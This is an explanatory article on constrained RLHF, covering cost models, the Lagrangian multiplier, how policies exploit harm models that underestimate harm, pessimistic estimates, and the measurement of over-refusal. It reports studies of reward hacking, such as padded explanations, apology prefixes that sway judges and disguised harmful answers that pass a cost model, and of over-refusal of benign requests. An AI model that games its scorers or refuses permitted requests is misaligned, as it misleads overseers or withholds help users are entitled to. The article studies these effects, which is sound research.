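# Pessimistic and uncertainty-aware harm-cost estimates in constrained RLHF

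## Constrained RLHF and the learned harm cost

Constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback (constrained RLHF) trains language models to be helpful while keeping their harmfulness below a set limit. A developer trains one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. The language model then learns to earn high helpfulness scores while keeping its average harm score below the limit. The limit applies to these scores, which are only learned estimates of harm, so training can steer the language model towards dangerous answers that the harm scorer rates as safe. To allow for such errors, pessimistic methods use a harm estimate higher than the scorer's best estimate. As a result, the language model may refuse more harmless requests.

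*Unsafe compliance* means responding to a harmful request with harmful help, such as working instructions for making methamphetamine. *Over-refusal* means refusing a benign request or giving an answer with no substance, such as declining to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

### From comparisons to a reward

Nathan Lambert's online RLHF Book describes ordinary RLHF as having three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preference data to train a reward model, and then optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model.

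Preference data are comparisons: an annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response $y$ has a score $r(x,y)$ and that only the gap between two scores matters:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

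With a gap of zero, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 2, the higher-scored response has an 88% chance. The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. It is trained to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$ over the annotators' choices, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

The model under training is the *policy*, written $\pi$: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score well. Left unchecked, this would drag the policy towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting:

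$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### Separate labels for help and harm

A single preference label combines judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the constrained design, gives the example prompt "How to become a serial killer". One response answers it fully and in good order, while the other refuses and points out the legal risks. An annotator who must name the better response has to decide on the spot how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Dai and colleagues instead asked annotators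 to judge the two separately, so the full answer wins on helpfulness and the refusal wins on harmlessness.

Their annotators first checked each prompt-response pair against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when a single label covered both.

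*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides a large dataset of this kind, with safety labels for 333,963 prompt-response pairs and 361,903 comparisons on each of the two criteria. Its annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a response was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which response was less harmful. The yes-or-no label is more reliable than the harm ranking, which follows the label by placing every safe response above every unsafe one.

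The successor dataset, which Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) presented in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, has 265,000 labelled pairs from 44,600 prompts, 166,800 preference comparisons, 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. In a test using this dataset, the model fine-tuned from Alpaca2 (a Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions) won 94.0% of harmlessness comparisons with its starting point when trained on separate labels, and 88.6% when trained on single labels. For the older Alpaca1, the figures were 86.5% and 86.1%. The separate-label runs also used the constrained algorithm, while the single-label runs used ordinary RLHF, so the differences cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

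### Why the cost model needs a zero

A ranking can establish that one response is more harmful than another, but not that either is harmful. Suppose a cost model, which is trained to score harm, gives two responses costs of $+3$ and $+1$. Subtracting 4 from both gives $-1$ and $-3$. The gap is still 2, so the Bradley-Terry loss is unchanged, but both responses are now classified as safe instead of harmful. A lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) covers the general case, and the definition it relies on, as restated in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), allows a different shift for each prompt.

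This freedom doesn't matter for a reward model, because the policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, and adding the same amount to all their scores doesn't change the choice. It does matter for a cost limit, which compares a score with a fixed number, so the added amount can change whether the limit is met.

Dai and colleagues fixed the zero with the safe/unsafe labels. Write $s = +1$ for a response labelled harmful and $s = -1$ for one labelled safe, and let $y_w$ be the more harmful of a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful. The cost model $C$ minimises the average of

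$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big).$$

The first term is the usual ranking loss. The other two push the cost of each response toward the correct side of zero, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. A harmful response with a cost of $-1$ adds 1.31 to the loss, while the same response at $+3$ adds only 0.05. The extra terms still fit the Bradley-Terry model if we imagine a response $y_0$ with a cost of exactly zero. Each safety label then becomes a comparison with $y_0$, in which harmful responses rank as more harmful than $y_0$ and safe ones as less harmful.

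Both halves of the loss are useful. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. Without the classification terms, zero would not be a meaningful threshold for the average cost during training. Even with them, zero only approximately separates safe responses from harmful ones, since the cost models from the later training rounds misclassified about one in seven test responses.

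### From every response to the average

The goal that Dai and colleagues wrote down is strict: maximise expected reward subject to $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response that the policy might give. Reinforcement learning works with averages over samples and offers no easy way to guarantee this, so they replaced it with a limit on the mean:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0,$$

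with an optional offset $d$ that makes the limit stricter.

A limit on average cost allows individual responses to exceed it. For example, nine responses with cost $-2$ and one with cost $+10$ average $-0.8$, so the policy satisfies the constraint. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) reports a trained model whose average cost on 2,000 test prompts was $-0.58$, just inside the limit. The reported spread around that average was 16.70, so a large share of the model's responses must have scored above zero.

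### The multiplier

To train under the limit, Dai and colleagues used the Lagrangian method, which turns a constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight. The weight $\lambda \ge 0$ is the *multiplier*, and the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[ -\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \big].$$

For any $\lambda$, the policy maximises the combined score $r - \lambda C$. Suppose that, on the serial-killer prompt, the full answer has reward 3 and cost 2, and the refusal has reward 1 and cost $-2$. Their combined scores are $3 - 2\lambda$ and $1 + 2\lambda$. The full answer scores higher until $\lambda$ reaches 0.5, after which the refusal does.

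With the KL penalty included, the best policy for a fixed $\lambda$ has an exact form, which Liu and colleagues derive:

$$\pi_\lambda = \frac{1}{Z}\; e^{(r - \lambda C)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The formula takes the reference policy and reweights each response by its combined score. In the example, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that finds the two responses equally likely, $\lambda = 0$ favours the full answer by about 7.4 to 1, and $\lambda = 1$ favours the refusal by the same ratio. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that the average cost of this policy never rises as $\lambda$ grows, and call $\lambda$ a "shadow price" for harm. If the policy is over the limit, raising the price is therefore the right move.

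Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier. The rule in *Safe RLHF* is

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, \bar{C}_k,$$

where $\bar{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs (plus $d$, if there is one) and $\alpha$ is a step size. The opening round used $\lambda_0 = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $d = 0$. Suppose the average cost is $+5$, so the policy is over the limit. Then

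$$\ln \lambda_1 = 0 + 0.01 \times 1 \times 5 = 0.05, \qquad \lambda_1 = e^{0.05} \approx 1.051.$$

Harm now weighs about 5% more in the combined score. If the policy improves and the average falls to $-5$, the next update gives $\ln \lambda_2 = 0.05 - 0.01 \times 1.051 \times 5 \approx -0.003$, and the multiplier drops back to about 0.997. Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive and makes the steps grow with the multiplier. At $\lambda = 2$, the same excess cost of 5 would raise $\lambda$ by about 10%.

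In their implementation, Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost and divided the whole training signal by $1 + \lambda$. The KL penalty therefore grows relative to the reward as the multiplier $\lambda$ increases, so a policy under heavy pressure to reduce harm also stays closer to the reference policy.

### Results

Dai and colleagues ran the full procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Each round used new preference data and newly trained reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also searched by hand for prompts that made the current model respond unsafely, and added them to the prompt set. On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of those from the final model, Beaver-v3.

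A model that refused everything would score 0% on that measure, so the helpfulness result matters as much. Human judges compared the models in pairs, and on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, Beaver-v3 gained about 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. The paper doesn't report how often the models refused benign requests. The fall from 53.08% to 2.45% can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because the prompts, labels and scorers also changed.

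In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues replaced the adaptive multiplier with a fixed weight, training on the combined score $r - \nu C$ with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The low and high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, did better but still fell short of the adaptive multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. In theory a fixed weight can do just as well, because setting it to the value at which the multiplier settles gives the same optimization problem for the policy. The experiment therefore shows that the adaptive rule found a better balance than a coarse search over seven weights.

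The adaptive rule does not always settle at the limit, either, and can leave a model more cautious than the limit requires. When Liu and colleagues re-measured Beaver-v1, the model from the first round, its average cost was $-11.64$, far below its limit of zero, and its average reward was only 0.39. Their own model, with an average cost of $-0.58$, reached a reward of 4.26, though part of that gap comes from its stronger base model, Llama-2-7B.

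### What has followed

Much of the later work tries to keep the same objective but optimize it more simply. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the computational demands and instability of *Safe RLHF* to its multiple stages (two scorers, online reinforcement learning and multiplier updates) and surveys methods that train directly on preference pairs instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the estimated average cost exceeds the limit. Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model's weights unchanged. They find a suitable $\lambda$ on a small set of prompts and use $r - \lambda C$ to choose among sampled responses.

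The design has also spread beyond text. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that read images, and *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the separate reward, cost and multiplier for models that control robots. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes its harm signal from the original cost model that Dai and colleagues released, so it inherits any mistakes that model makes.

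*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) sets separate limits on the rates of unsafe compliance and over-refusal, each with its own multiplier. Han also works out how a biased scorer affects the true rate. The multiplier stops moving when the *scored* rate equals the limit, so if the scorer's average error is $b$, the true rate settles at the limit minus $b$. With a limit of 10% and a scorer that underestimates the harm rate by three percentage points, training settles at a true rate of 13%, and the multiplier does not reveal the error.

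## How a policy exploits an underestimating harm model

A cost model's average error depends on which responses the policy gives, and training changes those responses. A cost model that makes few mistakes on test data can therefore make many on the responses of a policy trained against it. Han's calculation doesn't account for this because it treats the average error as fixed.

### From test accuracy to chosen answers

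Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" cost model on data from all three rounds of *Safe RLHF* and tested it on data from the same rounds. It correctly identified the more harmful of two responses 70.44% of the time and gave 85.83% of responses a cost with the correct sign. The first-round cost model had given the correct sign to 95.62% of its test responses. In the second and third rounds, when the data included prompts that researchers designed to defeat the current policy, the figures were 84.54% and 85.88%.

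Newer harm classifiers also have trouble with this kind of data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores for the Qwen team's family of classifiers of about 70 on *Safe RLHF* responses and 87 on BeaverTails. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are harmful with the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags. Some of the shortfall may come from differences in how the datasets separate safe from harmful responses, rather than from classifier error.

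A cost model with 86% accuracy can look sufficient. Suppose 10% of a policy's candidate answers are harmful, and the cost model misjudges 14% of the harmful answers and 14% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 774 of the 900 safe answers and 14 of the 100 harmful ones. Only 14 of the 788 accepted answers, about 1.8%, are harmful.

Now let the policy draw 16 candidates for each prompt and give the accepted one with the highest reward. If reward were unrelated to harm, the harmful share would stay at 1.8%, however many candidates the policy drew. But suppose that missed harmful answers always earn the highest reward. One of them then wins whenever the 16 candidates include any, which has probability

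$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.14)^{16} \approx 0.20.$$

About 20% of prompts now yield a harmful answer, eleven times the earlier rate. With 64 candidates, the rate is 59%. The rate rises because the policy now selects answers whose harm the cost model underestimates, even though the cost model is no worse than before.

The assumption about reward is extreme but plausible in direction, because a full answer to a harmful request usually looks more helpful than a refusal. The calculation also assumes that every prompt has the same 10% rate of harmful candidates, and that both the candidates and the cost model's mistakes are independent. If the cost model instead missed every harmful answer on 14% of prompts and none on the others, the result would be $0.14 \times (1 - 0.9^{16})$, or about 11% of prompts.

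Reinforcement learning doesn't usually select a single response from a batch, but some methods come close. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes one that samples 160 responses, one per prompt, and trains on only the ten best and ten worst. Under the assumptions above, about two of the 160 would be harmful responses that the harm model missed, and these would be two of the ten best. The paper contrasts this method with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt and so mostly reinforces what the policy already does regularly.

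### A running example

A user might ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The policy can refuse, give a sound answer that lists the products to keep apart, or give a disguised harmful answer that phrases working instructions for making a toxic gas as a safety warning. The harm-cost limit is zero for each response.

| Response | Reward | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | −2 |
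| Sound answer | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Disguised harmful answer | 4 | −0.5 | +3 |

All three responses have an estimated cost below zero, so the policy that earns the most reward gives the disguised harmful answer. If the limit applied to true cost, the policy would give the sound answer. The limit applies to each response separately, so the failure does not come from safe answers offsetting harmful ones in an average.

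The multiplier does not correct for the cost model's underestimate. At $\lambda = 1$, the combined scores $r - \lambda C$ are 2 for the refusal, 3 for the sound answer and 4.5 for the disguised harmful answer. Dai and colleagues update the multiplier using the average of the cost model's own outputs, which is $-0.5$ if the policy settles on the harmful answer. With the settings of the opening round, their update rule then lowers $\lambda$ from 1 to about 0.995, which weakens the penalty on harm. Given the true cost of $+3$, the same rule would raise $\lambda$ to about 1.030.

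Raising the multiplier $\lambda$ by hand would never give the sound answer the highest combined score, because the cost model's estimates for it and the disguised harmful answer are too close. The harmful answer scores highest until $\lambda$ reaches about 2.67, and beyond that the refusal does.

A KL penalty slows the policy's move towards the harmful answer. Suppose the reference policy gives the refusal 49.5% of the time, the sound answer 49.5% of the time, and the disguised harmful answer 1% of the time. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula for the best policy $\pi_\lambda$ then gives the results below, where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

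| Policy | Disguised harmful answers | Average estimated cost | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 12% | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 52% | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 98% | −0.5 | +2.9 |

The cost model looks accurate on the reference policy's responses, where the estimated and true average costs agree to one decimal place. As optimisation gets stronger, the true average rises above the limit while the estimated average stays below it.

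### Sampling error and model error

Write $c^*$ for the true cost and $C$ for the cost model's estimate. A developer who scores $n$ responses from policy $\pi$ measures the average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i C(x_i,y_i)$. The true average cost differs from this number by

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c^*] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i C(x_i,y_i) = \underbrace{\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i C(x_i,y_i)\Big)}_{\text{sampling part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[c^* - C]}_{\text{model part}}.$$

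The sampling part of the error depends on which responses happen to be drawn, and the doubt about it is called *sampling uncertainty*. It shrinks as the developer scores more responses. If individual costs have a standard deviation of 4, the typical sampling error is 0.2 with 400 independent responses and 0.02 with 40,000.

The model part is the cost model's average underestimation on this policy's responses, which is about 3.4 in the example with $\beta = 0.25$. Scoring more responses doesn't reduce it, because that only gives a more precise estimate of the cost model's average score, which is still too low.

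Training can enlarge the model part without changing the cost model. Let $w = \pi / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the factor by which training has made a response more or less likely. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c^* - C] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c^* - C] + \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(w,\; c^* - C).$$

A test on the reference policy's responses measures only $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c^* - C]$, the average error before training. The covariance is positive when training favours the responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. At $\beta = 0.5$, training makes the disguised harmful answer 52 times as likely, and the model part grows from 0.035 to 1.82.

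Cost models also overestimate harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports a case in which the *Safe RLHF* cost model rated a safe answer unsafe. Such errors may balance the underestimates on a test set, but they may no longer do so after training, because the policy moves away from answers whose harm is overestimated and towards answers whose harm is underestimated.

### Why cost models misjudge harm

Scarce data is one cause. When the training data contain little information about a kind of response, its score depends on chance details of training, such as the order of the examples. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for one correct answer about who created Superman varied widely.

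This is *model uncertainty*, and Banerjee and colleagues use a small simulation to show how it misleads a policy. The policy chooses among three options using only noisy estimates of their rewards. The option with the lowest true reward has the noisiest estimate, so it sometimes appears to be the best. In 39% of 1,000 simulated runs, optimising against the estimates did worse than choosing at random.

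Random label noise, by contrast, pulls costs towards zero. Annotators for *Safe RLHF* often disagreed about safety, and Dai and colleagues accepted a batch of labels if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample they checked. If the cost model were trained only on the safe/unsafe part of its loss, and annotators called a response harmful with probability $q$, the best-fitting cost would be $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. That is 4.6 when 99% of annotators call the response harmful, 1.4 at 80% and 0.4 at 60%. The sign is still right, but the harm looks milder, so a smaller gain in helpfulness can outweigh it. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of $q$ more precise but wouldn't raise $q$ itself.

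A labeller may make the same mistake every time, which neither scarce data nor random noise explains. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, looked for such mistakes in 11 language models used as safety judges. They took responses to 576 safety-related prompts and paired each with a copy that differed only in beginning with an apology. The two versions are equally safe, so a sound judge should call a tie or favour each equally often. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, GPT-4o by 83 and Claude 3 Haiku by 67. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R preferred the version without the apology.

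The likely reason is that models often apologise when they refuse, so apologies and safety go together in the data. A policy under training could learn to put "I'm sorry" before a harmful answer. The effect was smaller in a more realistic test that compared responses from two different models, where adding apologies to one model's responses shifted its win rate by at most 15 points. All 11 judges are older models, but the larger ones were not consistently more robust than the smaller ones. Close agreement with human annotators did not reliably indicate robustness either.

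Blind spots matter more when the policy is more capable than its labeller, because it can write answers whose harm the labeller can't recognise. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, studied this situation on two preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They trained a weak model on one third of the data with human labels, had it relabel another third, and trained a stronger model on the new labels. On the remaining third, they counted how many of the strong model's errors were made confidently on examples where the weak model was close to 50-50. These errors were most strongly associated with how much the strong model's confidence varied.

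By design, this measure excludes cases where the weak labeller is confidently wrong. Those mistakes are harder to detect than ones made with low confidence because the labels carry no sign of uncertainty, and every cost model trained on the same labels is likely to learn them.

### Evidence that training finds the errors

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for experiments on overoptimisation by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training policies against a weaker proxy. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the proxy score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell, but notes that the gold score was itself the output of a model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, call this divergence "the canonical signature of reward hacking". According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era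 of Large Models* (2026), the gap grows predictably with the strength of optimisation, and methods that train directly on preference pairs show a similar decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

A judge with roughly the accuracy of the *Safe RLHF* cost model can quickly become less accurate as a policy trains against it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of criteria and gave undeserved credit on 10.3%. Of the credits the policy newly gained during training, all three panel models rejected 39%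 early on and 65% by the end. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria, the rejected share was much lower, staying between 15% and 21%. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that the two checkers made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was to credit an answer that met only one of two required conditions.

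The panel's verdict in that study was still an opinion, whereas Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. Their model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action by naming the features that decided the outcome. One verifier checked that an explanation named enough features but did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the verifier's score was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three decided the outcome. Training on the true reward instead raised it to 0.871.

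Verifiers that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly with the same amount of ranking error. A generous verifier corresponds to a cost model that underestimates harm. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and models, generous verifiers again did more damage, but the size of the difference was very uncertain. The padding loophole reduced true reward by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally.

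They also found that verifiers did little harm when their scores had the wrong level but a nearly correct ranking. This finding doesn't extend to cost limits, which depend on the level of the scores as well as their ranking.

An error in a harm model does no damage until the policy produces outputs that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies against language models that judged maths answers, including one judge built to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the result. In one run, the policy began exploiting this loophole at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy, which had not been pushed towards the loophole beforehand, produced only 5 relevant answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit it. The damage also depends on the policy's capability. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave a small model better initial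 training, the damage from the padding loophole rose from a negligible 0.017 to 0.087.

How a policy exploits a scorer depends on the direction of the scorer's errors. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images to answer benign questions and refuse risky ones, using a crude reward rule that strongly favoured refusals. The reward rose while a much larger model judged the answers to be getting worse. That judge classed 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's responses as reward hacking, and 18.3% of the 32-billion-parameter model's. The main exploit was refusing benign questions, which is the opposite of what an underestimating cost model encourages.

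The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* comes closest to constrained RLHF because it describes training a policy with a learned harm judge and a learned helpfulness reward together, although the penalties were fixed, with no multiplier. A response that the harm judge classified as unsafe scored at most $-10$, a refusal scored at most $-5$, and any other response received its helpfulness score. The Qwen team trained one version of Qwen3-4B on this combined reward and another on the harm judge alone. Two models not used in training, WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, then rated the responses to 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. The results below are for the mode without extended reasoning.

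| Training | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Harm judge only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Harm judge and helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

When trained on the harm judge alone, the policy refused almost everything, and both raters rated its responses safe. When training also rewarded helpfulness, WildGuard rated 1.9% of responses unsafe and Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe. The selection effect would produce this pattern, since a reward for helpfulness favours harmful answers that the harm judge misses, and a similar classifier may miss them too. But the two raters differed by 17 points before training, so Qwen3-235B may just apply a stricter standard. Human ratings of the responses where the raters disagree would help separate the two explanations.

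## Over-refusal and how to count it

The policy that the Qwen team trained only on a harm judge looked safe while refusing almost everything, because a harm score doesn't distinguish a correct refusal from a failure to help. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to make a toxic gas, but refusing to list the cleaning products that a household should keep apart makes the user less safe. A cost model may rate both refusals as equally harmless.

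### What counts as over-refusal

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that several large developers share, under which a model over-refuses when it declines to help although a safe and plausible answer exists. In terms of cost, this means the request $x$ has at least one answer $y$ that addresses the question and has a true cost $c^*(x,y) \le 0$. Whether a refusal counts as over-refusal therefore depends on the available answers, not on how alarming the request sounds. In one of the paper's examples, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Some answers would mostly help thieves, but a safe and useful one exists, so a flat refusal is an over-refusal.

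Answers with no substance count too, as in the second row below.

| Request | Response | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | A statement that the model can't help with killing | Over-refusal |
| How do I kill a Python process? | Advice to be careful with computers, and no command | Over-refusal |
| How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day? | The limit on the packet, and a warning about other medicines that contain it | Full answer |
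| What makes ammonium nitrate explode? | The chemistry and the history of storage accidents, without instructions for a bomb | Safe completion |
| How do I make a bomb from ammonium nitrate? | A refusal | Correct refusal |

The Python question is easy to classify because only its wording resembles a harmful request. The dosage question depends on context, so the label "benign" has to apply to the whole conversation. If the user has just written about wanting to die, a careful judge could rate giving the dose as harmful, and a supportive reply that leaves it out would not be an over-refusal.

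Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a harder dosage case. The model declined to name an injection dose the user asked for, then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic graded conservatively and flagged many responses of this kind as harmful because of their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A drugs charity might call the same response a good safe completion. Judges need written guidelines to settle such cases, and two studies with different guidelines will report different rates for the same model.

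The ammonium nitrate question is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer the safe part of such questions. The training reward penalises responses that break the safety policy, more heavily for severe violations, and rewards all others for helpfulness. A refusal can earn some of the helpfulness reward if it includes an explanation and alternatives. Under the definition above, leaving out the bomb instructions is not over-refusal, because they were never safe to give, but refusing to explain the chemistry as well would be.

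### Why caution favours refusal

Suppose a pessimistic method adds $k$ times an uncertainty $u$ to each estimated cost, so a larger $k$ means more caution. The table extends the cleaning-products example with invented uncertainties and a sound answer on a topic rare in the training data, such as fumes from an unusual pottery glaze.

| Response | Estimated cost | Uncertainty $u$ | Pessimistic cost, $k=1$ | Pessimistic cost, $k=2.5$ |
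|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −2 | 0.1 | −1.9 | −1.75 |
| Sound answer, common topic | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Sound answer, rare topic | −1 | 2 | +1 | +4 |
| Disguised harmful answer | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | +2 |

With a limit of zero for each response, $k=1$ rules out the disguised harmful answer on the common topic and keeps the sound one. On the rare topic it rules out the sound answer too, so the policy has to refuse. At $k=2.5$ the policy refuses on both topics. The refusal itself would stay within the limit until $k$ reached 20.

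A limit on average cost has a similar effect through the multiplier $\lambda$. The sound answer earns 2 more reward than the refusal, so the refusal scores higher once $\lambda$ times the gap between their costs exceeds 2. Without pessimism, the threshold is $\lambda = 2$. With $k=1$, it falls to about 1.4 on the common topic and 0.7 on the rare one. Adding the same amount to every cost leaves the gaps unchanged, but it can push the average over the limit, and $\lambda$ then rises until the policy refuses more.

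Cost estimates for refusals plausibly have low uncertainty because refusals are so alike. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals were versions of one stock sentence. The safety data used to train any cost model probably contains many such sentences labeled "safe". But *Certifiable Safe RLHF* shows the *Safe RLHF* cost model rating a refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". Training a policy against that cost model would favor refusals that don't mention the topic at all.

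The usual proofs for constrained training also assume that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a policy is easy to find if usefulness doesn't matter, because it can refuse anything that might be unsafe.

Safety training can also make a model refuse benign requests that resemble harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that it teaches the model to refuse in response to cues in harmful training prompts, and that many of those cues are harmless in themselves. A model that sees "how to kill" mostly in harmful prompts may learn to refuse prompts that contain it. More safety training can then increase refusals of both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes.

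### Benchmarks and their faults

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types of resemblance, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games, historical events and the privacy of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by small edits to the safe ones, such as replacing "a Python process" with "a person". These help identify models that score perfectly on the safe prompts by complying with everything.

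Two annotators labelled each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A typical partial refusal warned that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggested ways to pass the time. The 2023 model Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. A study could therefore report its over-refusal rate as 38% or almost 60%, depending on whether it counted partial refusals. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals from the same model to 14%.

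XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant, so a bland answer passes. The test is also small, so a measured refusal rate of 5% has a 95% margin of error of nearly three percentage points, and even a model with no refusals could have a true rate of about 1.2% on prompts of this kind.

OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts that Cui and colleagues generated automatically. They had one language model write harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrite each into five milder ones, then kept the milder prompts that a majority of three other models judged safe. A hard subset contains the about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. OR-Bench also includes 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. Cui and colleagues considered XSTest too easy by 2024 because Llama-3-70b answered nearly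 all of its safe prompts properly.

Automatic generation introduces label errors. In a comparison with expert labels, the three-model panel labeled 16% of harmful prompts safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the accepted prompts are harmful if 10% were harmful before filtering. A perfect model would refuse those prompts and so have a measured over-refusal rate of about 1.8%. The hard subset may have a higher share of these errors because it consists of prompts that several models refuse, including any they were right to refuse.

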